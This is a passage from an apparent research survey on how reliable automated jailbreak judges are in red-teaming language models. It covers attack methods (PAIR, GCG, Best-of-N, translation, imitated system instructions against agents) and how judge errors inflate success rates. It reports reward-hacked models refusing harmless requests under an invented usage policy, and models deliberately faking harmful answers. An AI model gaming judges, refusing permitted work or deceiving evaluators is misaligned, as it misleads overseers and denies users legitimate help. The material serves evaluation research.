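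These designs can disagree almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 harmful requests for each. Attacks that translated the request into a less common language had a success rate of 96.0% by keyword matching, 62.7% by a trained classifier and 2.7% by a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers read 50 replies from one target and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. For an attack based on fiction, however, the judge using StrongREJECT's criteria was more lenient than the classifier, with a success rate of 37.3% compared with zero.

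*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. Precision is the share of flagged replies that the majority called harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that the judge flagged. The success rates in the last column are calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
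|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with instructions | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with instructions | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with instructions | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The three models with instructions may have had low recall partly because they are small and Gao did not tune the instructions. The HarmBench classifier flagged nearly all the harmful replies, but also about 16% of the harmless ones. A HarmBench classifier also supplied the reward in Tava's experiments.

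Mu ran five instruction-based judges on a larger model and got better results. JADES did best, with accuracies of 92.3% and 95.2% on two sets of human labels, where it wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks. But accuracy can hide many false successes. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the second set are real successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would be right 78% of the time. On this set, JailbreakBench's judge had an accuracy of 85.5% but a precision of 64.7%, because 30 of the 85 replies it flagged were not real successes.

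### Why agreement may not survive training

A judge's agreement with people is averaged over the replies in a validation set, but training the attacker changes which replies the judge receives. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of ordinary harmless replies, but 60% of a rare kind that makes up one in every 1,000. In a validation set of 1,000 harmless replies, the rare kind would add about 0.6 expected errors to about ten others, too few to notice. An attacker that learns to draw out only the rare kind would have a measured success rate of 60% without causing any real failures.

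Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relationship for one try per request:

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. In the earlier example, where the judge wrongly counts one in ten failed attacks as successes at random, TPR is 1 and FPR is 0.1.

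In practice, a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) vary with the target and the attack. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of all attacks succeed against each of two targets, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The average measured success rate is nevertheless 60% for the first target, where the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 30%, and 46% for the second, where they are 76% and 16%.

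Judges also make errors in real cases. One judge flagged replies containing only a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text. Two others often misclassified a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Invented answers also cause false verdicts, and attacks that append nonsense strings to a prompt may produce more of them.

The clearest experiment on training models against a judge comes from outside red-teaming. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed Gao, Schulman and Hilton's design with newer models. A large open model, gpt-oss-120b, replaced the human raters, and smaller judges learned to imitate its scores for general helpfulness and safety. One judge, with 14 billion parameters, reached an agreement of 88 with gpt-oss-120b, on a scale where 0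 is chance and 100 is perfect. Models trained against this judge still came to receive nearly the highest possible scores from it, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges delayed this divergence, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Giving the judge detailed marking criteria raised its agreement to 90, but the models still exploited it.

Judges that reasoned before scoring had about the same agreement, at 86 to 89, but the models trained against them also got high scores from gpt-oss-120b. When the researchers inspected more than 100 outputs from one of these models, every one refused a harmless request, cited an invented usage policy and praised its own refusal. The same model beat a standard competitor about 90% of the time on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. High agreement did not predict which judges would stay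 reliable when models were trained against them, and a second, stronger judge did not expose the failure.

An attacker in red-teaming has less control over what the judge reads, because the target writes the reply, and this should make such exploits harder to find. But an attacker can also get false successes without an exploit, by trying often enough.

### False successes add up

Testers often count a request as successfully attacked if any one of many tries works. Suppose every reply is in fact harmless, and the judge wrongly flags each one with probability f, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false success in K tries is

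1 − (1 − f)^K

| Harmless replies wrongly flagged | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 3.9% | 33% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Even if a judge is wrong about only one harmless reply in 200, at least one false success is more likely than not after 139 tries. The best result in Mu's comparison was an error rate of 3.9%, well above the 0.5% assumed here.

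False successes affect training as well as the final count. If all 1,536 attacks in one of Tava's batches failed, a judge with an error rate of 0.5% would still report about eight successes. Most of these would be the only success in their group, and GRPO gives a lone success the largest possible advantage.

Over many tries, a search accumulates both real and false successes, and the real ones can be hard to find. Suppose a target model gives a harmful reply on 0.1% of tries, and the judge flags every harmful reply but also 0.5% of harmless ones. About five out of six flags are then false, so a search that stops at the first flag will usually stop at a harmless reply.

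In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found the same limit for models that write programs and resample until one passes its tests. More tries cannot reduce the chance that a passing program is wrong. Once they accounted for the harm from false positives, the best number of tries was often below ten.

The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly over requests. If they are concentrated in a few requests, fewer requests have a false success. For example, a judge might wrongly flag 10% of harmless replies to one request in 20 and none for the rest. Its average error rate is still 0.5%, but after 100 tries only about 5% of requests have a false success, compared with 39% when the errors are even. Concentration helps less when the attacker learns from the judge's verdicts than when its tries are random, because concentrated errors form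 a consistent pattern that the attacker can learn.

Some errors come from randomness in the judge. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that a judge can give different verdicts on the same reply, so it counts an attack only if several separate calls to the judge all return "harmful". If a judge wrongly flags a borderline reply 20% of the time, requiring three agreeing verdicts cuts that to 0.8%. The paper goes too far in calling every attack that passes "genuinely harmful", because a judge that consistently misreads a harmless reply as harmful will still pass the attack.

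Sampling more replies can raise the measured success rate even without an attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 the same 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one reply per request, the success rate was 0% under both keyword matching and the judge with StrongREJECT's criteria. With 100 replies per request, it was 100% under keyword matching and 50% under the judge. Some of the successes the judge counted are probably real, because a model that refuses once may comply on a later try. Without human labels, nobody can tell how many are judge errors.

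### Human labels for attacked models

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected such labels on a large scale. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models from Google, Meta and Alibaba, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- repeated plain requests
- GCG, which optimises a string added to the prompt
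- a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide the search
- PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt
- Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a prompt

People rated 6,642 replies from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. The raters assessed whether the target complied, regardless of whether its instructions would work. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired others for the remaining 4,272. When they checked 90 of the hired raters' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

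They then tested four judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. For the main comparison they selected 2,746 replies, half harmful and half harmless for each combination of attack and target, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. On replies to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier scored 45% for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

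A badly chosen threshold does not explain these results. Schwinn and colleagues also calculated how often a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold. For JailJudge on Llama's replies, the rate ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack.

They also followed several attacks through optimisation. The share of replies that people rated harmful stayed roughly flat, judge scores did not rise consistently, and the replies did not become easier to classify.

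A judge's false positives can change how attacks rank. On the smallest target, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but it had the lowest after the researchers corrected each rate for the share of flagged replies that people rated harmful. Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 tries per request, and at that limit even a judge that wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless replies would produce about 50 false successes per request.

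### How far "near chance" applies

To save money, Schwinn and colleagues only had people label replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Most attacks fail, so people would otherwise have spent most of their time labelling obvious refusals. This filtering also makes the sample unusually hard to judge. Suppose an attack produces 1,000 replies, of which 900 are refusals that every judge classifies correctly. StrongREJECT flags the other 100. If a second judge is right about 55 of those, its accuracy is 55% on the flagged replies and 95.5% on all 1,000.

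The result suggests that a second judge may be nearly useless for checking the first one's successes. This is a serious problem for red-teaming, since the flagged replies are the ones that earn the reward. The result does not show that judges are at chance on everything a target writes. The HarmBench classifier classified 90% of the replies correctly in Gao's test, which included other models and attacks but no filter of this kind.

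The paper's description of the sample contains an error. It reports 1,437 harmful replies (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 21.6% of 6,642 and 5,205 is 78.4%. The percentages must be the wrong way round, because the paper also reports that the number of replies falls steadily from rating 1 to rating 5. In that case, the three harmful ratings together can't make up more than 60% of the sample. (The introduction also gives the total as 6,442, but the two batches of labels add up to 6,642.)

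If the counts are right, people rejected nearly four out of five of StrongREJECT's flags. The paper calls this "relatively balanced", but neither reading supports that description. The figure depends on how many replies the researchers took from each attack, so it doesn't measure StrongREJECT's general precision.

The filter also limits what can be concluded from the flat line for human-rated harm. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 1% of replies at the start of an attack and 40% at the end, and half the flagged replies are harmful both times. The line stays flat at 50%, while the share of all replies that are harmful rises from 0.5% to 20%. In an appendix, Schwinn and colleagues similarly suggest that attacks mainly overcome the target's refusals without making the replies that follow any more harmful, and that the filter had removed most refusals. Optimising against an unreliable judge can still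 increase real harm. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) reports that an attack improved this way kept a clear advantage after a correction based on human labels.

This objection applies less to the finding about Best-of-N, because a success rate counts only flagged replies. However, the finding comes from a single target.

The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flagged replies were real successes and errors were independent, ten flagged replies would include at least one real success 92% of the time. But errors on the same request are probably correlated, so the actual figure is likely lower.

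### What a five-judge panel rejected

Adding more judges is an obvious remedy. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, Franco (2026) attacked three of Anthropic's models with automated methods. During each attack, a language model scored the replies and guided the search. Afterwards, five judges from five companies reviewed every reply the scorer had flagged, and Franco counted a success only if at least four of them agreed. The table gives the share of flagged replies that met this threshold.

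| Attack method | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 15.5% | 29.6% | Not run |
| TAP (a branching search) | 54.4% | 59.9% | 93.8% |
| PAP (a single persuasive rewording) | 55.2% | 54.1% | 71.8% |

For Opus 4.8, these rates change which method looks best. The panel confirmed 7.7% of PAIR's attempts and 8.5% of TAP's as successes, which implies that the scorer flagged about 49% and 16%. A developer who relied on the scorer would have concluded that PAIR was about three times as effective as TAP, although it was slightly less effective by the panel's count.

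PAIR's low survival rates are consistent with false successes accumulating. It had up to 96 tries per request (12 rounds in each of eight parallel searches) and stopped early when the scorer reported a success. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of optimisation, because the methods produce different kinds of prompt and PAIR covered only 38 of the 55 topics for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5. TAP also optimises against the scorer, and its successes survived about as often as those of PAP, which does not.

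TAP on Fable 5.1 had the highest survival rate, with 93.8% of flags surviving. It was the only case in which the attack model scored its own attempts. The rate is higher than one might expect, since a model could be lenient with its own attacks. Franco had also switched to a newer attack model for Fable 5.1, so the high rate could be due to the attacker, the scorer or the target.

A survival rate can differ from precision because the panel can also be wrong. Franco read a small sample of unanimous verdicts and found no systematic errors, but nobody has checked the panel against human labels on a large scale. The panel also reviews only what the scorer flags, so it can't recover successes that the scorer missed.

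### When one judge decides

Gemini 3.8 Flash was much stricter than the other four judges. It confirmed 20.0% of the 6,840 flagged attempts, while the others confirmed between 58.3% and 66.5%. Those four agreed with one another on 81% to 89% of attempts, but with Gemini on only 53% to 59%. Either Gemini missed many real successes or the other four shared a tendency to accept false ones, and the votes alone can't show which.

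The panel confirmed an attempt when at least four of its five judges voted for it. It confirmed 3,217 attempts in total, and Gemini voted for at most 1,368 of them. So in at least 57% of the confirmed cases, Gemini was the only dissenter.

Franco also reports how the success rate changes with the number of votes required, for the two methods used on all three models.

| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
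|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest rate in every row, so its place in the ranking is fairly secure, but the order of the other two models depends on the voting rule. Franco writes that requiring five votes instead of four cuts every model's rate by a similar factor, but the factors are 4.2, 3.3 and 2.0. A reply can't get five votes without Gemini's, so the last row largely reflects which replies Gemini accepts. Franco takes the widening gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 as a sign of real harm, but it could also mean that Gemini judges one model's replies less strictly than the other's.

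An earlier version of the study, which used three judges, had the opposite problem. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of everything it received, so its vote carried almost no information and the panel's rule effectively required only one other vote.

### Why more judges add little

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far this holds for nine language models from seven companies. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

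n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise this above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy barely helped.

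Schwinn and colleagues found the same pattern in red-teaming, although judging harm is a different task from Kohli's, and Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. On several requests, their four judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. They also measured each judge's accuracy on replies that the other three had misclassified. For three of the four judges, it was between 17% and 30%, compared with 51% to 59% overall. If the judges' errors had been independent, each judge's accuracy would not have depended on the others' mistakes. Averaging the judges' scores did not produce a clear correlation with human ratings either.

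Panels can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels in online shops. The panel outperformed every individual judge, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 votes by Kohli's formula. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helps more than adding a new set of instructions.

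Even a modest correlation can undo most of the protection a second judge offers against false successes. Suppose two judges each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless replies, and an attack counts only if both flag it. The chance that both are wrong about the same reply is

f² + φf(1 − f)

If the two judges' errors are independent (φ = 0), the chance that both score a harmless reply as harmful is 0.0025%, and the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless replies is 2.5%. With the correlation that Kohli found, these chances rise to about 0.2% and 86%. With only one judge, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 harmless replies is 99%.

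## Harmful-looking text and actual harm

A judge that always agreed with people could still reward the wrong thing, because people use "harmful" to mean several different properties. The raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, for example, judged only whether the model complied, so an attack could count as a success if it got the model to write malicious code that would not run.

### Four properties behind one label

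A target complies if it tries to do what the request asked. Its reply is specific if it gives details that someone could act on, and correct if acting on them would work. The reply makes harm more likely if it leaves a person better able to do damage than they would have been without it.

| Reply | Complies | Specific | Correct | Makes harm more likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal | No | No | – | No |
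| An eager opening, then generalities | Yes | No | – | No |
| Ten precise steps with a fatal error in the sixth | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Ten precise steps that work and are in any textbook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Ten precise steps that work and that the user could not have found | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A judge that looks only for compliance and detail gives the last three replies the same score.

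Correctness matters a great deal when the request is for code or a technical procedure, although faulty instructions can still injure the person who follows them. It does not matter for some other requests, such as a threatening letter, which has no facts to get right, or a false rumour, which does damage because it is false.

A reply can also contain harmful material that nobody asked for. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) does not count such a reply as a success if it strays too far from the request. It sorts replies into finer categories by comparing them with a reference answer, which may contain mistakes because language models supply the knowledge for it. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that the usual evaluations lack criteria specific to each request, which leads to misleading conclusions about how well attacks work.

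### Empty jailbreaks

The case for StrongREJECT begins with a failed attempt to reproduce a published jailbreak result. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time, and printed the beginning of a reply that seemed to explain how to make a bomb. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated the attack and read the full replies. Most were vague or incoherent, and the bomb-making replies they printed contained nothing usable.

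"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" criticises the requests used in earlier tests as well as the judges. Existing collections included questions that no reply could answer, such as one asking for a cancer diagnosis without listing any symptoms. The paper's own collection has 313 requests that the major developers all prohibit. Each has a factual answer that a person with internet access could write within an hour, so people can check the replies, and publishing them reveals nothing that isn't already available. For the same reason, even a perfect reply hardly makes harm more likely.

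To test judges, five people rated how fully the attack had worked in each of 1,361 replies from four models under 17 attacks. The table compares several judges with the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Judge | Average score minus human score | Rank correlation |
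|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 rating harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with instructions | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | −0.02 | 0.90 |

Keyword matching tended to rank the attacks in the opposite order from people, so an attacker trained on it would be pushed towards the emptier ones. The moderation classifier instead tended to underrate harm. Its score was off by 0.76 on average for replies that people considered at least partly harmful, perhaps because calm instructions contain little toxic language.

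StrongREJECT is a clear improvement, but it can't check correctness because its judge receives the request and the reply without an answer key. The judge's instructions, which Nguyen and colleagues reprint, are to note errors but choose the higher score when unsure. A wrong answer can get full marks if the judge doesn't detect the mistake.

Souly and colleagues suspected that attacks were producing empty replies by making the target less capable. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests even without an attack, so any drop in quality had to come from the attack. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the attacks applied. In both tests, the attacks best at overcoming refusals tended to lower performance most. The exam result is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on a judge.

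Some attacks did elicit substantive answers. Taking the highest-scoring of the 37 attacks for each request gave average StrongREJECT scores between 0.95 and 0.99 on three ordinary models. This method also favours answers that the judge mistakenly scored too high, so the true averages are probably somewhat lower.

### The jailbreak tax

Checking whether instructions for a weapon work takes expertise. Even an expert could not tell how much an attack had damaged the answer without knowing what the same model would have written with no safety training. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, got round both problems by making harmless questions forbidden. They made models refuse school mathematics or multiple-choice biology questions, attacked the models, and marked the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy lost:

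tax = (original accuracy − accuracy under attack) / original accuracy

Original accuracy is the model's accuracy before it was made to refuse. Accuracy under attack counts only the questions the attacked model answered.

Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. The researchers then used a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, to make it refuse mathematics. PAIR got it to answer again, but only about 8% of its answers were correct, a tax of 91%. Countermanding the system prompt did not reduce accuracy, and filling the prompt with many examples of compliance reduced it only slightly. This shows that the model could still do the mathematics and that PAIR caused the loss.

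An attack's success rate had no clear relationship with its tax, so training with a reward for compliance can favour the less useful attack. Suppose one attack gets an answer 90% of the time and 10% of those answers are correct, while another gets an answer 40% of the time and 90% are correct. Out of 100 tries, the first produces 9 correct answers and the second 36, but the first earns more than twice the reward.

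The 91% figure comes from an artificial set-up. For a more realistic test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to involve subjects such as bombs or drug trafficking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused because of its own safety training. PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy fell by at most 26% compared with similar problems reworded with unicorns and potions, so strange wording alone does not explain the drop. They also cite an earlier benchmark, AgentHarm, where agents lost little ability, though it tested only one attack.

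None of the eight attacks used a model trained by reinforcement learning. PAIR is the closest, since its language model revises prompts in response to a judge. If an attacker were rewarded only for the target's compliance, training would not discourage wording that impairs the target.

### Menacing tone, missing facts

A target can also give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) found that many apparent jailbreaks were hallucinations, and proposed checking whether replies are accurate and their contents work. *Confusion is the Final Barrier* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what models know about crime and whether judges notice when the facts are missing.

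Four models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, answered questions about drugs, weapons and financial fraud that were drawn from manuals and underground forums. On true-or-false questions, the models were right 62% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They also answered each multiple-choice question three times, with the four options in a different order each time. Depending on the model and settings, they were right all three times on 41% to 62% of the questions.

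The models passed 82% to 84% of the questions when one correct answer in three attempts was enough. Random guessing would pass 58%, so the jump is less impressive than it looks, though Yan and colleagues take the result as a sign of considerable hidden knowledge.

The test of judges used 50 harmful questions with factual answers. The facts in the answers were then replaced with invented ones, while the malicious tone was kept. Four models judged the answers, each under five sets of instructions. Although the answers no longer contained real facts, 11 of the 20 combinations flagged at least 90% of them. Under JailbreakBench's instructions, every model flagged 98% to 100%. One combination flagged none, but a judge that hardly ever flags anything could get the same result.

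These verdicts are mistakes only if the judge is supposed to measure correctness. A judge that measures compliance should flag an answer in which the model tries to help with a crime but gets the facts wrong.

Yan and colleagues conclude that attacks optimised against such judges "inevitably" drift towards toxic language instead of real knowledge. They did not train an attacker to test this, and "inevitably" is too strong, since a target that knows the facts may include them whenever it complies. Their result still shows that an attacker would often earn the same reward with or without the facts.

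### Answers that are wrong on purpose

A target model might instead be able to answer correctly but give a reply that sounds harmful and contains deliberate errors. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026) studied such replies in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. They gave models harmful requests and told them to choose between refusing, complying and faking an answer. The research newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro faked an answer 59% of the time. Rates varied widely even within model families. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, Grok 3 rarely faked answers, while Grok 4 often did.

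The researchers also instructed models to write fake harmful answers and gave them to eight judges, including HarmBench's and StrongREJECT. The fakes misled all eight, and more capable models wrote more convincing ones.

According to the newsletter, this measures which options models choose from a list and what they can do when told to, but not how often they fake answers unprompted, during a benchmark or a real attack. That is a fair objection to the claim that fakes already distort safety scores.

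One experiment matters for reward hacking even if models never fake harmful answers unprompted. According to the Paper Notes summary, the researchers told a target model to answer harmful requests with fakes, then ran an automated search for attacks against it. The search settled on prompts whose replies HarmBench's classifier counted as harmful, although an estimated 96% of the replies were fake. That estimate comes from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the target's internal activity.

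### A trial with real people

Correct answers still might not help anyone do harm. To measure whether they do, researchers have to compare people who have the answers with people who don't. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers off.

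Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five without them (6.6%), a difference well within chance.

The models may have helped with parts of the work. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models also had a higher completion rate on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The researchers devised a pooled analysis of the tasks after seeing the low completion rates, and it estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have hindered people slightly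 or helped them a lot.

The trial was too small to settle the main question because far fewer people finished than the researchers had expected. At the observed completion rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The trial does show that a model can give good replies without helping people succeed in the laboratory. Models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but in the trial they often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials. Participants who used them submitted their first request for materials sooner, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

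A trial like this cannot supply a training reward. It took nearly 24,000 scheduled hours of laboratory time and produced nine full successes, none of which anyone could trace to a particular reply. A single run of Tava's attackers required judging 36,864 replies. Also, no responsible tester would reward an attacker for helping people complete dangerous work.

The result also does not cover later models. The newest models in the trial date from August 2025, and participants got them partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, since newer models, specialised tools and more practised users could all change it.

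### Grading severity

Developers who can't run a trial for every attack have begun to grade how serious each one is. In 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for attacks that unlock help with hacking, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Graders score four things and add up the results:

- how far the attack takes someone beyond the tools they already have
- how many different hacking tasks it works for
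- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily a criminal could find it

An attack whose first score is zero is rated CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Unreliable output lowers the first score, because a user gains less if they need an expert to pick out the answers that work. Graders can raise the final level if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

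Anthropic illustrates the first score with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. An attack that got a model to find the flaw before other tools could do so would have been serious. The same output would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A judge needs information about what other tools can do, in addition to the request and the reply, to distinguish these cases.

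The scale measures risk to the public, not the value of a discovery to testers. An attack that a trusted finder keeps confidential scores zero for how easily criminals could find it. Most attacks found by a developer's own attack model would presumably get the same zero, including ones that expose a serious weakness.

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes how the company Scale grades the request and the reply separately. Graders first score the request without seeing the reply, because a dangerous reply can make an innocent question look malicious. They then score the reply by what the user would still have to supply. A user who receives an explanation must still write the code and find a target, but one who receives working code only needs a target. Graders rate a working scanner as a medium finding if the user wanted to check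 their own code, and as a critical one if the user named a victim.

A severity score that depends on the request as well as the reply would need to be used carefully as a reward. An attack model that chooses its own request could raise the score for the same reply by naming a victim, although the target model might then be more likely to refuse. Fixing the request in advance would prevent this.

Scale's published comparison of six models uses a simpler measure. A language model counted a reply as a violation if it had an offensive purpose and was specific enough to act on. On 1,849 prompts, the worst model, whose weights are public, had a violation rate of 44%, while the two best closed models stayed below 1%. These figures measure compliance and detail, but not whether the code would work. Oathout and colleagues recommend that security experts judge what a coding agent built.

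### The case for testing compliance

A developer who wants to know whether a target's refusals hold has good reason to ignore whether its answers are correct. A model that tries to help with a crime but gives a useless answer has still failed to refuse, and the same attack could draw a useful answer from a later model that knows more. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Haiku answered between 20.5% and 36% of the multiple-choice questions correctly in every order of the answer options, depending on the subject. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a newer model, answered 66.5% to 70% correctly. The models also did well at planning harmless tasks with the same structure as harmful ones, so missing facts may have been their main limitation.

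Checking whether a model's answers are correct takes experts, and an answer key for dangerous questions is itself dangerous. Compliance is easier to define and label, although automated judges often misjudge it.

How many wrong answers a stronger model would correct depends on why they were wrong. Errors caused by gaps in knowledge should become rarer as models improve. Errors caused by the attack itself may not, since Nikolić and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy stayed high for most attacks on Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Deliberately fake answers become harder to spot with stronger models, but they still lack the dangerous information.

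Fake answers also complicate training on attacks. A compliance judge counts a fake answer as a failure by the target, so training teaches the target to refuse instead. A developer may want that anyway, because an open refusal is honest and a model that learns to fake answers might do so in other situations.

A high compliance score is therefore good evidence that a target's refusals failed. Testers also have to check the answers before they claim that an attack gives people working instructions. None of the eight judges that Panfilov and colleagues tested could check answers reliably.

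## Rewards based on verified outcomes, comparisons and harmless targets

When a target can use tools, testers can check what it did instead of judging what it wrote. For example, a program can check whether money moved in a simulated bank account. Where no such check exists, testers can ask a judge to compare two attempts instead of scoring each alone. They can also include targets with nothing wrong with them, so that inventing a problem lowers the attack model's reward.

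### Checking what the target did

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot with a check of this kind. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated email, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The target, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, could use the tools in these accounts, while the attacker, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, could only send it messages. An attack succeeded if the target made the specified tool calls with the right details or leaked specified sensitive text.

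On 41 tasks outside the training set, the success rate rose from 1.7% to 67.0%. The starting rate is low because the researchers picked tasks on which the untrained attacker succeeded at most 6% of the time. They created the tasks by changing names and wording in a smaller set of handwritten scenarios, so some test tasks may closely resemble training tasks.

The verified outcome was only part of the reward:

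R = (success + coherence) × quit × refusal × gibberish

Success is 1 or 0. Coherence is a language model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how sensible the attacker's strategy looks, whether or not it works. The other terms are penalties that multiply the reward by 0.5 if the same language model detects a refusal in the conversation, by 0.4 if the target ends it, and by as little as 0.1 if the attack is repetitive or garbled.

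Nellessen and Kachman added the coherence rating because successes are rare early in training. But it means that an unsuccessful attack can earn more than a successful one. A failure with a coherence of 0.9 and no penalties earns 0.9, while a success with a coherence of 0.5 earns only 0.75 if the target refused at some point before giving in. In a run without the coherence rating, the attacker still reached 58.5%, so most of the improvement did not depend on it. (The two runs also differed in how many turns the attacker had in training.)

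The attacks did not stay varied, even with a reliable check. The attacker converged on short commands that imitate system instructions, although the researchers had expected elaborate persuasion. The table compares its success rate against other models with that of the same attacker before training, under plain instructions and under instructions that suggested strategies.

| Target | Untrained, plain instructions | Untrained, strategic instructions | Trained |
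|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B (the training target) | 0.5% | 1.7% | 67.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 26.1% | 9.5% | 57.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 28.3% | 56.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not available | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

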